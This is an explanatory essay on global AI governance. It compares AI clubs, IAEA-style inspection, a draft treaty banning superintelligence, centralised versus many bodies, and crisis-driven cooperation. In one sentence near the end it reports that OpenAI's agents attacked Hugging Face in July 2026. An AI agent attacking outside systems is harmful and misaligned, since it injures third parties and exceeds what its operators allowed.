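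China can also withhold things that other countries need. In October 2025 it announced wide new controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used to make chips and many other products. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to suspend several of their newest trade restrictions for a year, including most of these controls. The threat helped China win trade concessions, and China could make a similar threat against an AI club.

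Any catastrophe caused by a developer in the lax club would still harm members of the strict one, and competition from the lax club would tempt them to relax their own rules. Starting with the largest AI powers would avoid this if they could agree on a standard. As in the climate model, having both the United States and China among the founders would put more pressure on other countries, but no outsider would be strong enough to make those two obey the club's rules.

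## What could a single global body add?

A global body that included both the United States and China could inspect the developers most able to build a dangerous model, which neither country's club could do in the other's territory. It is much less clear that it could punish either country. Nuclear inspectors have caught several governments breaking the rules, but other governments then had to agree on a penalty, which sometimes took years or never happened.

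### Five different jobs

Proposals for a global AI body vary widely. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. One would assess the science, one would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one would give more countries access to advanced AI, and one would carry out safety research. Governments would impose most of the penalties and could, for example, block AI imports from uncertified countries. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

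These jobs don't all require the same members:

| Job | Does it need every major developer state? |
|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | No, but a state that stays out can dismiss the findings more easily |
| Standards | No, because outsiders can adopt them too |
| Inspection | Yes, if members want to know that no rival is racing |
| Sanctions | No, but it needs states with power over the offender |
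| Joint research or development | Only if the project is meant to replace a race |

The usual model for scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. One of its assessments had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the dangers of advanced AI is much thinner, and companies hold much of the data. *International AI Institutions* also cites the objection that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments. An AI panel would start with less agreement. It could still be valuable, since governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether sanctions are worth their cost.

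A global body's standards can spread beyond its full members. Many countries outside the full membership of the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, follow its rules because they think the rules serve their interests. But international standards usually take a long time to write, and a model that was at the frontier one year may be outdated the next.

Inspection can mean anything from countries reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to foreign inspectors visiting data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that governments find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks. The treaty banning chemical weapons has an inspectorate, for example, but governments never agreed on one for biological weapons.

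A few willing countries could start a joint safety project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Safety research is partly a public good, so sharing its cost would reduce underfunding. However, the project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need studying. It would also need access to those models. Outside researchers can run many tests through an ordinary connection, but to study a model's inner workings they need its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Sharing the weights would create a risk of theft.

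The institution that shares access to AI could admit only countries that accept safety rules. Such rewards were good at starting cooperation in the models by Góis and colleagues. But here the reward is the technology the rules are meant to control, so a generous programme could spread dangerous systems.

### How nuclear inspection works

In 2023 Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how the developer used the resulting system.

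The IAEA dates from 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check that they aren't diverting nuclear material. Inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements and install cameras and seals. If the agency's board of 35 countries finds a violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council. No country has a veto on the board, but each of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions.

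| Country | Board's report to the Council | Council's response |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | No sanctions over its nuclear programme until October 2006 |
| Iran | February 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | None |

The North Korean case shows that inspection can succeed even when enforcement fails. In 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let them visit two suspicious sites, and the board reported it to the Council. With China abstaining, the Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. It imposed sanctions 13 years later, after North Korea had left the treaty and tested a bomb.

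Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can also miss things. They visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s but mostly saw the sites Iraq had declared, and they learned the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider rights of access, but only in countries that agree to them.

Negotiators found a way around the veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, but none could use its veto to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. But Russia and China rejected the move, and sanctions do less damage when large trading partners ignore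 them.

Some governments have turned to force. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the United States later joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The attacks damaged nuclear sites but also left the agency knowing less about what remained.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and many experts think more countries would have nuclear weapons without it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and with North Korea they make four exceptions in more than half a century. That is a respectable record for limiting the spread of a weapon, but it would be a poor one if a single exception could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

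The comparison with AI has a more basic weakness, which is that the IAEA has done little inspecting in the United States and China, where an AI agency would have to start. Both are among the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that those five offer.

### A treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to deal with this by putting the two powers in charge. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. Their draft agreement would ban AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until developers can create it safely, which might take decades.

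The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and other countries could join later. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

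The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in just over four years, and would not require approval. The Security Council took about that long to sanction Iran after its secret nuclear sites became public in 2002. If an AI agreement were enforced as slowly, governments could lose control of the technology while they argued about a single case.

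Members would enforce the agreement themselves. They would deny advanced chips to outsiders and could respond to violations with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could try to disrupt a dangerous project. These measures would put great pressure on a small country, but only the United States and China could put comparable pressure on each other. Each would comply largely because the other could start racing again if it didn't, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

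*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that if leaders understood that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, fear of conflict might deter them without much formal enforcement, provided they could verify what the other side was doing. This argument is strongest when both governments believe the danger is high. Enforcement matters most for a government that thinks it can win safely, because it has less reason to hold back.

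The United States and China would both have to take part, and eventually other countries too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody stopped developers elsewhere, the next one might catch up in a couple of years.

They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. It would mean giving up useful AI, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They therefore propose starting with openness and confidence-building, and adding restrictions in stages.

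### One body or many?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons for AI from the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most trade rules, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

Their first argument for a central body is that it would have more authority. The WTO's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. The second is that a central body would make policy more coherent. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that destroy ozone with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. It therefore worsened global warming, which another treaty was meant to limit, and governments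 did not agree to phase down the substitutes until 2016. Taking part in one body also costs less than taking part in several, which matters most to poor countries and charities.

But central bodies take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The larger number of parties explains part of the difference, though more ambitious terms may also have contributed.

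A central body can also fail to adapt when circumstances change, and lobbyists need to win over only one institution. If the body becomes ineffective, it may still block a better one, and a public failure could discredit later proposals. Cihon and colleagues add that having many separate forums also leaves room for capture, because rich countries and companies can afford to send people to all of them.

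A global AI body might also struggle to set rules strict enough to change what states do without losing the states that matter most. Governments weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body would be worse than none. They suggest watching whether existing institutions coordinate by themselves, as separate trade agreements did under the WTO, although that took decades. Regular renegotiation and rules that expire after a fixed time could make a central body less brittle.

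Later proposals are designed to combine speed with wide membership. Ho and colleagues suggest that a few leading AI states could tackle urgent risks first, but warn that other states may be harder to recruit later. Scher and colleagues keep the executive council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Another possibility, from the review of institutions, is a central organisation that coordinates many existing ones.

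The case for many bodies depends on what happens when one fails. Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised system collapses completely only if all its parts fail at once. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 90% chance of working. If one working body is enough, the system is almost certain to succeed. But if each body oversees different developers, and any one of those developers could cause a shared catastrophe, all five bodies must work, which has only a 59% chance of happening. A single, equally reliable body would have a 90% chance of working. That advantage disappears if agreeing on a worldwide body makes its rules much weaker.

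### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence every year but don't tell governments what to do. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

Since 2024, national AI safety and security institutes have compared methods and jointly tested models through a network that began with nine countries and the EU. China was not a founding member, and its own proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation emphasises sharing technology and aligning countries' rules.

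The United States and China opened a separate channel after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026. Axios reported that they had agreed on a continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

| Arrangement | Main job | Can it sanction anyone? |
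|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence | No |
| UN global dialogue | Host discussions | No |
| Network of national institutes | Develop and compare tests | No |
| China's proposed organisation | Share technology and align rules | No such power announced |
| US-China dialogue | Discuss risks and incidents | No |

The UN Security Council could in principle order sanctions over AI if it judged that a project threatened international peace. But the United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council could not act against either one. The United States has also rejected international efforts to centralise control of AI, as Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council in September 2025.

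### Would a crisis change this?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding global rules are close to impossible while the United States and China put national advantage first. They think a serious AI crisis might change that by making the consequences of doing nothing too serious to ignore, and they want governments to be ready with draft treaties and emergency contacts.

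Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Experts understood how the panic spread, and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulation and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks.

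In 2017, the malicious software WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain improved its own emergency planning, but no international body had the authority to take charge, and little changed globally. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet governments argued over its origins and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it hurts all the major powers, has a clear cause and falls in an area with trusted experts and existing institutions.

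Three main cases can't establish this, especially when their outcomes were already known. The Montreal Protocol is a partial counter-example. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 alarmed governments, but they agreed to act before it had caused a human disaster. Preparation also mattered later, because governments had a draft of the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons years before they were willing to adopt it.

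The successes didn't produce a global body that can impose sanctions either. The Financial Stability Board can't fine a bank, and national regulators enforce the capital rules. Governments adopted treaties on early warning and emergency help only five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants followed in 1994, but it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. This history suggests that an AI crisis is more likely to lead to shared information and standards than to a powerful global enforcer.

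The events of 2026 support the same conclusion. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September the United States and China agreed on their incident channel, which is similar to the emergency line Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended in March. The attack may have helped, but the two governments were also negotiating over trade, so the timing alone can't show what caused the agreement. The attack didn't meet the conditions for a lasting global agreement, because it did no comparable harm to China.

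A larger accident might not unite governments either. If a Chinese model damaged American power stations, the United States might demand inspections, or it might speed up its own development. An accident large enough to overcome every objection could be the catastrophe the new body was supposed to prevent.

### Could a global body survive success?

Governments might pay for a global body out of fear after a crisis, but that fear fades when nothing goes wrong. In the 2013 model by Vasconcelos and colleagues, players similarly stopped funding the global institution once free-riding had disappeared.

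Compulsory funding would solve this problem. If everyone had to pay the tax of 0.03, every contributor in a successful group would earn 0.87, and nobody could earn more by leaving others to pay. A free-rider would pay the same tax plus the fine of 0.3 and earn 0.67.

No authority can compel governments to pay the way a government can compel its citizens to pay taxes. The IAEA charges its members according to a fixed scale, and a country that falls two years behind can lose its vote. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has a similar rule. The United States stopped paying its UNESCO dues in 2011 after the agency admitted Palestine. It no longer valued membership enough for the loss of its vote in 2013 to persuade it to pay, and it left at the end of 2018.

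A levy on AI chips might be harder to avoid, because a few manufacturers could collect it before the chips reached their buyers. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, and those companies have since raised their planned investment. A 0.1% charge on the original sum would raise $527 million, roughly the IAEA's regular annual budget. The governments of the countries where the manufacturers operate would still have to require the levy.

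Inspections also need to continue when inspectors find nothing. If the body sent inspectors only after a suspicious event, a developer could race in secret until someone noticed. Permanent inspectors would keep the chance of detection high and let members see that their rivals were still complying. Members would have to keep paying for the inspectors, just as they would pay into a punishment pool even when there was nobody to fine.

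The IAEA's history suggests that this kind of institution can last. The agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than six decades, through the Cold War and many disputes among its members. But for long periods its members held its budget almost flat after inflation while its workload grew. An inspectorate funded by fixed dues can therefore survive but still lack the resources to do its job.

The rules that make a body adaptable can also make it easier to abandon. Regular renegotiation lets members update a limit on computing power, but it also gives unhappy members repeated chances to demand concessions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no end date, but a country can leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it would leave.

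Scher and colleagues propose denying advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, to deter members from leaving. A country that imports all its chips would have a strong reason to keep paying its dues and admitting inspectors. The threat would be much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and it will weaken against China as China's own chip industry improves.
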